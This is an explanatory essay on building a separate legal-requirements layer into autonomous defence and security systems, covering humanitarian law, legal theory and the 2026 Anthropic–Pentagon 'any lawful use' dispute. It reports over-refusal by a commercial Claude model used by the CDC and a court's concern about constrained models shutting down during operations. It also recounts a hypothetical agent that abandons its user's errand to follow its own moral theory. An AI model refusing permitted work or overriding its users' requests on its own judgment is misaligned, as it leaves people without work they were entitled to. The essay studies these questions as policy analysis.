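# Legal principles as a layer of objectives for autonomous systems in defence and security

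## Goals, values and legal principles in teams of people and machines

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Armed forces, police forces and rescue services are beginning to use such systems in teams of people and robots, usually to reduce risk or add capability (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024, *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*). These systems need a standard for choosing actions well, which can come from the mission's goals, the values of the team and its society, or the law. A *legal layer* is the part of a system's objectives that represents legal requirements, kept separate from the mission's goals and from anyone's values.

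The three-way split comes from a short paper on trust between people and robots, and its running example is a bomb. Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023), in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, imagine a team that has to defuse one. What the team should do depends on the heading:

- As a goal: defuse the bomb.
- Under a legal principle: defuse it without loss of human life.
- Under a social value: defuse it even if someone dies, where that saves the lives of many others.
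- Under a team value: accept a death, but keep the team of people and robots able to carry on with its mission.

The physical task is the same each time, but the social value and the team value both permit an outcome that the legal principle rules out, and it is not obvious how the team should handle this conflict. Hunt and colleagues say that values could "fill the gap where legal principles fail to provide guidance". This fits a case in which every way of defusing the bomb leads to a death, so nobody can satisfy the legal principle and it gives no further guidance. It fits less well if a slower and safer method exists and somebody prefers the fast one, because the value then overrides the law. The example does not specify which case applies. It also cites no statute or treaty as the source of the duty to avoid loss of life, so it illustrates the form of a legal principle more than the content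 of any actual one.

The paper defines goals as "pre-defined ends, aims or objectives" for the people or robots in a team. Values are "those ends deemed worth pursuing", a phrase from the legal scholar A. T. Williams, and an individual, a team or a whole society can hold them. The paper's social values include liberty, justice and democracy. Legal principles are "norms laying down essential elements of a legal order", a definition the paper takes from Williams, who took it from the jurist Armin von Bogdandy. Principles carry obligation and set the bounds within which a team may act.

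Williams's definition reflects its subject, the philosophy of European Union law. A norm that lays down an essential element of a legal order is much more general than a speed limit or a no-fly zone. Anyone building a legal layer has to turn that general norm into requirements that apply to a particular robot in a particular situation.

Hunt and colleagues summarize the scheme as "Principles command; values recommend; goals direct." They add that principles are binary while values are not, though this claim is open to dispute.

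### What people and robots can share

Hunt and colleagues argue that people and robots can align on goals and legal principles, but that values have to stay with people. Aligning roughly means that both pursue, or respect, the same thing. A machine can do that only if someone has written the thing down clearly enough for the machine to check an action against it. A goal is already an explicit statement of intent, and they think it "might" be possible to codify legal norms too. Their precedent is the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed in 2009 for a weapon's targeting system. The governor could overrule the choice of a target if that choice broke a rule. Although it is called "ethical", Hunt and colleagues regard the rules in such a governor as much like their legal principles.

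Values are different, on their account, because they are shared preferences, an idea taken from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and because the action they support depends on the situation. In a society that prizes both liberty and life, people dealing with a bomb in a street must still decide on the spot which goal comes first and what outcome they could accept. The authors are "skeptical" that anyone could codify this well enough for a machine to evaluate an action.

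They want team members to observe or infer the when, where, who, what and why of each other's actions. The first four apply in much the same way to people and robots, but "why" differs. A robot's actions depend on codified principles and the priorities among its goals. A person's actions also depend on standards of performance and acceptable outcomes shaped by individual, team and social values.

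Hunt and colleagues give reasons for this position, but no experiment in their paper tests it. Their planned trial used small wheeled rovers and a conflict between "selfish" goals, such as saving battery power, and goals that help the team, such as marking hazards. It included no laws for the robots to follow. They firmly doubt that machines can share values, but say only that machines "might" share legal principles. They also write that legal principles define a mission's constraints only "to some extent" and need to be filtered through values that suit the situation. If that is right, machines can share only part of the law.

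The scheme arose in a UK project about trust, with law as one ingredient, which explains some of its emphasis. According to the University of Bristol's *Satisficing trust in human-robot teams*, the project grew out of a May 2022 workshop on robots for national security organised by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder. "Satisficing" means reaching a level that is good enough for the circumstances. The university's project record gives the dates as 1 February 2023 to 31 January 2026. Researchers from Birmingham, Bristol, Loughborough and University College London took part, with backgrounds ranging from robotics and machine learning to law and criminology.

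Webb and Hunt (2026) restated the scheme after the project ended, in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*. They define principles more concretely, as "applicable laws and regulations" that impose constraints and obligations on behaviour. People are still responsible for keeping a robot's goals in line with values, and these people now explicitly include commanders and political decision-makers far from the scene. Webb and Hunt also give a better example of where values come in. A robot is watching a target building when a civilian nearby needs help to get out. They would have the robot pass the choice between watching and helping to a human teammate.

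### What makes a system autonomous

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive of the UK Ministry of Defence, describes an autonomous system as one that takes high-level goals from human operators, perceives its surroundings and chooses a course of action from several alternatives. It does not depend on human oversight, though humans may still oversee it. Its overall activity may be predictable while its individual actions are not. An automated system also runs with little human involvement but performs only pre-programmed actions.

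This distinction matters for law because a lawyer can review an automated system's possible actions in advance and remove the unlawful ones. An autonomous system composes its actions as it operates, so no complete list exists, and the legal limits have to apply when it chooses them. Someone has to build those limits into the system or be ready to intervene.

The Royal Navy's minehunting boat *Ariadne* is a defence example. It is 12 metres long, sets out from a harbour or a mother ship, and is part of a system for finding and destroying sea mines without putting sailors at risk. The UK government's announcement, *First uncrewed mine countermeasures vessel delivered to UK Royal Navy*, calls it "end-to-end autonomous". When a sister boat arrived in April 2026, the Royal Navy's report, *All set for Adventure as second autonomous mine warfare ‘primary system’* (2026), used "autonomous" in the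 headline but "remotely-controlled" in the opening sentence. A boat can plan its own search pattern while a person decides what to blow up, so it makes more sense to ask which functions are autonomous than whether the boat is.

The Bristol project's intended security use was searching buildings. A rover goes through rooms looking for a suspect package or a gas leak, chooses its own route and reports what it finds. Webb and Hunt consider building searches well enough understood for full autonomy. Their example of high trust and low moral stakes is a slow rover mapping an empty building, but the stakes rise when people are present.

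Neither machine is necessarily a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It strikes when sensor readings match a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites close-in weapon systems that defend against incoming missiles as present-day examples, usually supervised by a person who can call off the engagement. A weapon that is autonomous only in its navigation does not meet this definition.

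The ICRC and the ministry define autonomy differently. The ICRC counts a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because nobody intervenes between laying it and the explosion. By the ministry's test, a landmine would be automated, because it has only one possible action. The definition at the start of this section is closer to the ministry's, because a legal layer only makes sense for a machine that can choose between actions.

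### The law that applies

Most of the law that binds a defence organisation does not concern the use of force. The Ministry of Defence lists employment, privacy and procurement law alongside the law of armed conflict, and a search robot that films people's homes raises questions about privacy before it raises any about force. However, the stakes are highest when force is used, and most of the work on encoding law has focused on that area.

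International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to an armed conflict fight. Much of the debate about autonomous systems concerns its rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The principle of *distinction* permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering may not be attacked. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change. The ICRC notes that a civilian truck used by an army to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way.

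*Proportionality* prohibits an attack whose expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Incidental harm is death or injury to civilians, or damage to civilian objects, in an attack directed at a military target. A lawful attack may therefore kill civilians, and the limit on incidental harm is not a fixed number. Those responsible must weigh the harm against the advantage before the attack, based on the effects they can reasonably foresee, including indirect ones such as the consequences of damaging infrastructure that a city relies on.

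*Precautions* are duties of care in planning and carrying out an attack. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm looks likely to be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

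Many of these rules apply to "attacks", which the main treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977, defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Defusing a bomb is not an attack, so the proportionality test, as worded in the treaty, would not determine whether a wartime disposal team may risk a life. The team would still owe civilians constant care. The bomb-disposal example that introduced the scheme therefore falls mostly outside the rules that people most often want to encode.

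*International human rights law* sets the standard for policing, including when soldiers do police work such as dispersing a crowd. It starts from everyone's right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life. The United Nations Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) permit intentional lethal use of firearms only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. In war, a soldier may generally attack people because they are enemy combatants, whereas a police officer must consider what a person is doing now and try less harmful means first where they could work. "Proportionality" also has a different meaning in policing. The IHL test compares harm to bystanders with military advantage and leaves out harm to the combatant under attack, but in policing harm to the suspect counts. A designer who reused a military system's proportionality check in a police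 system without accounting for this difference would get a badly wrong answer.

*Rules of engagement* are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. They are based on law, policy and the needs of the mission. They may be narrower than the law but can't lawfully be wider. For example, IHL might allow an attack on an enemy truck while the orders forbid opening fire first, perhaps because the government wants to avoid escalation. A soldier who fires anyway breaks the orders but not necessarily IHL. Webb and Hunt apply the term to robots, using it for anything that tells human teammates which robot actions are permissible. Rules of engagement appeal to builders because they are more specific than treaties, but a layer built from them contains policy as well as law, and the policy can change with the mission.

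### Compliance and accountability

An act such as a strike or a search *complies* with the law if it meets the legal requirements that apply to it. *Accountability* belongs to people and institutions, and exists when an identified person or body must answer for what a system does and can face consequences. A robot could search a hundred buildings lawfully when nobody had worked out who would answer if it injured someone in the next, and a commander can be fully answerable for a strike that was plainly illegal. Better encoding of the law might therefore improve compliance without changing accountability.

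In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute distinguish two parts of respect for international humanitarian law (IHL), compliance and responsibility for violations. To comply, people must be able to foresee reliably whether a weapon's effects would break the rules, and to keep its operation within the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They must also be able to trace the weapon's operation and effects back to the humans involved, since otherwise no one could establish state or individual responsibility for a violation.

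Boulanin and colleagues found states and experts split over whether IHL regulates only the effects of military action or also requires human beings to make certain judgements along the way. The ICRC takes the second view, that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that to a machine process. On that reading, compliance would still be a property of the act, but the act would include how someone decided on it. A strike could therefore hit only lawful targets and still fail to comply because no person had made the judgement.

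The Ministry of Defence's directive puts law and accountability under different headings. Under the section on law, project teams are to take legal advice from the start and communicate any legal controls on a system's use. Accountability comes under "responsibility", one of five ethical principles, which also requires clearly defined means of human control. Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), from the Bristol project, try to locate responsibility more precisely. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, they propose marking two kinds of place in a description of the whole system: decision points, where an agent has a choice of action, and responsibility points, where an agent identifies the consequences of its decisions. For a bomb-disposal team, choosing whether to approach the device would be a decision point. Working out how an explosion at that moment would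 affect people nearby would be a responsibility point, and this could be done by an agent other than the robot that approaches the device.

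## Deciding whether law should be a separate layer

Hunt and colleagues put legal principles in a separate layer but defend this choice only briefly. A designer could instead combine legal requirements and mission success into a single score, or train a system on good conduct in general and expect lawful conduct to follow. The arguments for keeping law separate are that it is public, that recognised institutions settle what it requires, that it binds people who disagree about values, and that it is written down.

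People hold different values, and when a designer picks some of them for a machine, everyone who encounters the machine has to live with the choice. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) reconstructs a common argument in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as they should. The argument is that moral disagreement is deep and persistent, and nobody should impose values on others, yet AI systems have to follow some standard. Designers should therefore choose norms that came out of a fair public process and that no reasonable person could reject.

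Law seems to offer a ready supply of norms that people can consult even when they disagree about most other things. A pacifist and a general, for example, may both refer to the same treaty. Because the treaty is written down, engineers have a text to encode and outsiders have a standard to check the system against.

Law doesn't quite meet Baum's standard. A statute needs only a majority in a legislature, and a treaty needs only the consent of governments, so reasonable people often reject laws. But a law still applies to those who opposed it. This may make law more useful to a defence team than a norm everyone accepts, because the team can't wait for everyone to agree.

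### Testing the four claims in a military setting

Treaties and statutes are public, but much of what governs a mission is not. Armed forces commonly classify their rules of engagement because an enemy could exploit knowing exactly when soldiers may open fire, and governments keep much of their legal advice confidential. An outside tester could check a robot against the Geneva Conventions, but not against secret orders that narrowed what the Conventions allow on a particular patrol.

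The claim about recognised institutions is weaker still. No standing court rules on an attack before it happens, and each state mostly interprets IHL for its own forces. Domestic courts can settle what a law means, but they take time and their judges disagree. In September 2026 three US appeals judges interpreted a statutory definition of "supply chain risk" in a case that the AI company Anthropic had brought against the defence department. The definition covers acts that "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, two judges held that to "manipulate" something is just to operate or control it skilfully, so motive is irrelevant. The third applied the same rules of interpretation, but also looked at the legislative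 history, and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The statute concerns procurement rather than the use of force, but an engineer who had encoded its words a year earlier would have had to guess which reading the court would adopt.

Law does bind people who disagree, and this is the strongest of the four claims. IHL applies equally to both sides whatever their cause, and a soldier who resents the rule protecting wounded enemies must still obey it. But states are bound mainly by the rules they have accepted. The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and the United States is a party to neither, so a British robot and an American one in the same coalition team could need different legal layers.

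Customary international law has no authoritative text. It arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC published a long study of customary IHL in 2005, but US officials objected to its methods. Even where a text exists, words such as "feasible" leave much to interpretation.

So the premises hold only in part, and best for domestic statutes. Despite these problems, separation still has a more modest justification, because different people control the law and the mission. A commander can change the mission at short notice but can't change a treaty. If a designer combines legal duties and mission goals into one score, raising a search robot's reward for finding a bomb quickly may also change how much it will trespass, even if nobody intended that. With a separate layer, a lawyer can inspect the legal rules on their own, and an engineer can adjust the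 mission goals without changing those rules.

### Whether legal principles are binary

Hunt and colleagues mean "valid or invalid" when they call principles binary. They cite Habermas only through Williams's *Taking Values Seriously* (2009), and their one-line version is easier to misread than the original.

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas distinguished norms from values. Norms oblige people, are either valid or invalid, bind everyone they address to the same degree, and must be consistent with one another to be valid together. Values concern what is worth preferring, so they can be more or less attractive, vary in importance between communities, and compete for priority. Habermas counted legal principles as norms and warned courts against treating them as values. He argued that if a judge may weigh a right against any public benefit, the "fire wall" that protects the right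 collapses.

In this account, a norm is either valid or not. But a machine needs to determine whether a particular action complies with the norm, and that can depend on matters of degree. For example, the IHL rule on proportionality is valid, but applying it means weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Goals can also be binary, since a team either defuses the bomb or doesn't. Being binary therefore does not distinguish law from the other layers.

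Habermas considered cases in which two valid norms conflict. In his view, people then have to argue about which norm fits all the circumstances, and the norm they don't apply remains valid. This is a reasonably good description of what judges do, but it gives an engineer no procedure to implement.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin divided the law differently, into rules and principles. In *The Model of Rules* (1967) he argued that rules apply in an all-or-nothing way, so a valid rule settles any case whose facts fit it. Principles have weight, and a judge can acknowledge one and still decide the other way. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will, and the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property. The court refused, on the principle that nobody should profit from their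 own wrong. This principle is not a rule, because people do sometimes profit lawfully from wrongs, as when a trespasser eventually gains title to land, but it was a strong enough reason to decide Palmer's case.

On Dworkin's view, a designer should build rules as hard limits and principles as terms to be weighed. What Hunt and colleagues call a binary principle is close to Dworkin's rule, while many of the broad norms that lawyers call principles would be weighed. The case also shows the risk of hard limits, because a machine that treated the statute on wills as one would have given the murderer his inheritance.

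Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, went further in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985). For Alexy, people either fulfil a rule or they don't, but a principle requires them to realise something as far as the legal and factual possibilities allow. He called principles "optimization requirements". In later work he expressed the weighing of two principles as a formula:

$$W_{1,2} = \frac{I_1 \cdot W_1 \cdot R_1}{I_2 \cdot W_2 \cdot R_2}$$

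Here *I* is how seriously a decision against the principle would interfere with it, *W* is the principle's abstract weight, and *R* is how reliable the supporting evidence is. Alexy scored *I* and *W* as 1, 2 or 4, for light, moderate or serious, and *R* as 1, ½ or ¼. A result above 1 favours the first principle, and a result below 1 favours the second.

Suppose a search rover is outside a locked flat and its sensor suggests a gas leak. The first principle is the protection of life and the second is privacy. Staying out could interfere seriously with protecting life (4), which has a high abstract weight (4), but the gas reading is only plausible (½). Going in would interfere moderately with privacy (2), which has a moderate abstract weight (2), and the intrusion is certain (1). Multiplying the three numbers for each principle gives 8 for life and 4 for privacy. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so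 the rover should go in. If the gas reading is weaker (¼), the result is 1, a tie, and Alexy leaves ties to the discretion of whoever has authority to decide.

A machine can do the arithmetic easily, but each number in it is a legal judgement. Habermas objected that there is no rational standard for such weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. A designer who invents the numbers faces the same problem and also lacks a judge's authority.

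Alexy's theory offers a way to keep most of this weighing out of the machine. Once someone has weighed two principles under given conditions, the result is a rule for those conditions. Lawyers could weigh the principles in the gas-leak case in advance and give the rover the result as a hard limit, with an instruction to enter if the reading exceeds a certain level. This works only for situations the lawyers foresaw, so the rover would have to stop and ask about the rest.

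The rover's designer has weighed one legal principle against another. Nothing in Alexy or Dworkin implies that the mission should be weighed too. Mission goals such as saving battery power or keeping to a timetable are not legal principles, so a designer can leave them out of the weighing, however the system ranks its objectives overall.

### Law "filtered through values"

Hunt and colleagues don't explain how legal principles can set the bounds for a team and yet need to be "filtered through values appropriate to the situation".

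Perhaps values help people interpret the law. For example, someone has to decide whether it is feasible to wait another ten minutes while neighbours leave a building, and that person's values will affect the answer. The law still sets the limit, but a person has to judge where it lies. Alternatively, values might override the law, so that a team could break a rule if doing so would save enough lives, and principles would no longer "command".

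One passage in the paper supports interpretation. Hunt and colleagues consider an action that benefits both a robot and its team but breaks a set principle, and they hold that teammates should judge it negatively despite the benefit. Interpretation is also the only reading that gives a legal layer much of a distinct role, because a limit that any sufficiently popular value can override functions as one more value.

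Legal rules are also difficult to apply because the facts that trigger them are often uncertain. The paper's trust model already handles a similar problem by having team members estimate one another in probabilities, since they can only infer some things. But if a rule forbids a rover to enter an occupied room without consent, and the rover estimates a 20% chance that somebody is inside, someone still has to choose the probability at which it must stop. The rule is binary, and a statute is unlikely to supply that threshold, so how the law applies depends on how whoever sets it weighs privacy against the risk of missing a gas leak.

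### When law and morality disagree

Baum treats law and morality as separate domains that can impose incompatible requirements on the same agent, a view he calls normative pluralism. It differs from value pluralism, in which values such as liberty and life compete within morality.

Baum illustrates this with a story in which philosophers discover the correct moral theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers build it into every AI agent. A family sends one of these agents to do the weekly shopping, but it goes off to dig wells and never returns, because under the theory a machine should help the people in greatest need before it runs errands for the comfortable. Complete moral agreement would not settle what a machine should do for its user, or what the law requires of it. Baum's legal example is an agent that assassinates a tyrant, which would break the law even if it were morally justified.

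A lawful weapon can also serve an immoral war. Baum imagines two countries at war for purely economic motives, both using autonomous weapons that follow international law and their rules of engagement almost flawlessly. He uses the case to make the same point about safe weapons. A separate body of law governs whether states may go to war, so a legal layer built from IHL alone could approve every strike in a war of aggression.

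Baum responds by requiring people to specify the aim a system is aligned with, such as legality, and the standard for judging it, such as the law of a particular country. The degree of alignment depends on how much of the system's behaviour, across the relevant situations, is consistent with that standard. Each act can therefore be lawful or unlawful while the system is more or less law-abiding, which resolves part of the dispute about binary principles. The measure is poorly suited to weapons, because a system that behaved lawfully on 999 patrols and unlawfully killed a family on the next would still score 99.9%.

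He also accepts that requirements from different domains may conflict so that no agent could satisfy them all. Separate layers don't remove such a conflict, but they let an operator see which standard an action fails, which a single score would hide.

### Proposals to make AI follow the law

Legal scholars have recently argued for a legal layer in AI agents generally. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed "law-following AI" in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it, advanced agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the person or organisation they work for.

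The proposal borrows from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee who commits fraud on a boss's orders is still liable, because human agents keep an "independent obligation to follow the law". Otherwise employers could profit by having their agents harm other people. Soldiers have a similar duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. A government that replaced them with perfectly obedient machines would remove that check, and O'Keefe and his co-authors want to build it into the machines.

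*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, proposes a wider programme. Designers would make systems comply with legal rules made by legitimate institutions, use lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide how systems reason, and use legal concepts as models for building trust and cooperation.

Supporters of a legal layer discuss several difficulties. Legislators wrote existing laws for people, and conduct that is harmless from one person may do damage when a machine does it much faster or on a much larger scale. A police officer may generally watch a street, but a system that watches every street and remembers every face does something the officer never could, even if each observation is lawful. Many laws also depend on intent. Intentionally directing attacks against civilians is a war crime, and a designer has to find some substitute for intention before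 a machine can apply that rule to its own conduct. *Legal Alignment* also raises the problem of obeying the spirit of a law as well as its letter.

Laws can also be unjust. Governments have used them to enforce slavery and apartheid, and a machine that carried out every legal command would have helped them do so. Law-following AI can partly avoid this problem, because a system required to refuse unlawful actions doesn't have to obey every lawful command. Its designer can make legality a necessary condition for acting and still add other limits.

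The problem is harder when the state that operates the machine also controls the law. Changing a statute requires a legislature, but many of the rules that constrain an armed force rank below statute. The Pentagon, for example, can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, without asking Congress. Government lawyers can also reinterpret a law even when its text hasn't changed. If the legal layer updated automatically with official interpretations, it would offer little protection against the officials who issue them, but without any updates it would soon be out of date.

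### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic over whether the law should be the only limit on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

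On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater".

The government's main argument was about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He also said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, made the point more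 moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty in operations.

A vendor's values come from no recognised public institution and bind only those who have signed its contract. If these are reasons to keep values out of the legal layer, as the case for a separate layer holds, they are also reasons for a government to distrust a vendor that adds its own values.

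Anthropic gave different reasons for its two restrictions. On weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. A tool may be incapable of lawful use even when its user has permission to use it lawfully. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported this argument before the appeals court, in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Anthropic also said that it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

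The surveillance argument is the stronger objection to treating "lawful use" as a sufficient limit, because gaps in the law could let the department legally carry out the surveillance Anthropic fears. By contrast, if Claude can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, IHL may already forbid using it to select targets, so the two sides mostly disagree about who should judge its reliability.

Both sides' preferred limits were contract terms, not a legal layer in the technical sense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions on military use technologically, see the department's prompts or alter a model after delivery. An "any lawful use" clause would also have left the model unchanged. Limits inside a model can cause problems too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency,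 used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. This gives some support to the worry about over-restricted models, though it involved a commercial product, not the version Anthropic made for national security work.

The courts have so far divided. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the district court, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She noted that the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.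 Judge Lin, however, had found that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Neither ruling settles whether legality is a good enough limit, because Judge Lin's was based largely on retaliation and the appeals court's on the meaning of "supply chain risk" and on deference to the department.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

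Some members of Congress want to change the law that "lawful use" refers to. In June, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but argued that important gaps in the protection of civilians remained. If Congress enacted a rule like Kelly's, something close to Anthropic's contractual restriction on weapons would become public law, and an "any lawful use" clause would include it without a change of wording. The same clause would also permit more if Congress or the department relaxed the rules.

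## Sorting legal requirements by what a machine can check

Suppose a British bomb-disposal team takes a search rover into a block of flats in a foreign town. The country's government is fighting an armed group and has invited the British in, and an American unit guards the street outside. The rover finds its own way from room to room and carries a disruptor, which fires a jet of water to break up a bomb before it can go off. Anyone building a legal layer for this rover first needs a list of the law that applies to the mission.

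The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), says that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The rover may check whether an action meets a requirement, but the duty to meet it stays with the people who use the rover.

### Listing the law for one mission

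Some of the best-known treaties don't apply here. Additional Protocol I mainly covers wars between states, and this war is between a government and an armed group. Additional Protocol II covers some civil wars, but it is much shorter and has no detailed rules on precautions. Customary law supplies many of the missing rules. The ICRC's study of that law concluded that the main duties of precaution bind the parties to civil wars too.

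Domestic law still applies when the team is abroad. British soldiers remain subject to the criminal law of England and Wales wherever they serve, and the European Convention on Human Rights can apply overseas where British forces exercise authority over people. The host country's laws also apply, subject to any immunity the two governments have agreed. Rules of engagement further restrict what the team may do.

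The last entry is the mandate, the legal basis for the team's presence. Here it is the host government's invitation, but in other missions it might be a United Nations Security Council resolution. An invitation might cover one province and expire in June. The mandate is among the easiest legal requirements for a machine to check, because it amounts to a boundary on a map and a date.

The inventory must also include the declarations governments make when they join a treaty. Under Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. If the same team served in a war between states, an engineer working only from the treaty text would encode a stricter rule than the United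 Kingdom accepted.

Besides the text of the rule, each entry needs answers to the questions Boulanin and colleagues suggest asking: who must do what, when and where. "When" is especially difficult to answer for autonomous weapons, because people configure them in advance, based on assumptions about the circumstances when the weapon applies force. Boulanin and colleagues leave open how far ahead someone may lawfully make the judgements that IHL requires. The rover has a milder version of this problem, since a list of empty flats that was accurate at nine o'clock may be wrong by ten.

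### War, policing and coalition partners

If the police used the rover in a block of flats in Birmingham, most of the inventory would change, even if the building and the bomb were identical. IHL would no longer apply, and a 1984 statute would let the police enter a home without a warrant to save life or limb.

The threshold for lethal force is also higher in Birmingham. A police officer there may not shoot a sleeping suspect, although soldiers in the foreign town may generally attack a fighter who is asleep.

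Human rights law also covers earlier stages of planning. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who, they believed, were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and the car held no bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. A check that runs only at the moment of firing would miss such a violation.

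Policing rules are sometimes looser than military ones, so a designer cannot produce them just by tightening the military version. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. Each rule therefore needs a label for the situations in which it applies, and somebody has to decide which situation the team is in. Being in a war zone does not settle this, because an ordinary bank robbery there remains a police matter. The usual test for a civil war, from a 1995 ruling of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, is whether violence between a government and an organised armed group is "protracted". Governments dispute whether particular conflicts meet this test, and judges may settle the question only years later.

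International humanitarian law (IHL) and human rights law can apply at the same time. During hostilities, lawyers usually give priority to IHL because it is more specific. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that human rights law might take priority on questions nobody anticipated when states codified IHL, such as whether a human must control an autonomous weapon. If courts accepted this argument, an inventory of legal requirements for a wartime weapon would need human rights entries that many military lawyers would now leave out.

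The list of legal requirements can also change as soon as a system is put to a new use. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. A list drawn up for finding and disabling bombs would have helped little with that decision.

Coalition partners may also be bound by different treaties. The Convention on Cluster Munitions binds the United Kingdom but not the United States. It allows its members to operate alongside non-members, but a British team may not expressly ask for cluster munitions when the choice of munition is exclusively its own. Suppose the rover finds a rocket store and the team passes the location to the Americans, knowing they will fire cluster munitions at it. Lawyers disagree about whether this counts as forbidden assistance.

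Treaty memberships also change. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, and Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines that December. An inventory for a coalition therefore needs a date and someone to keep it current.

### Four forms of requirement

With the list complete, the team can sort it by how much judgement each requirement takes to apply.

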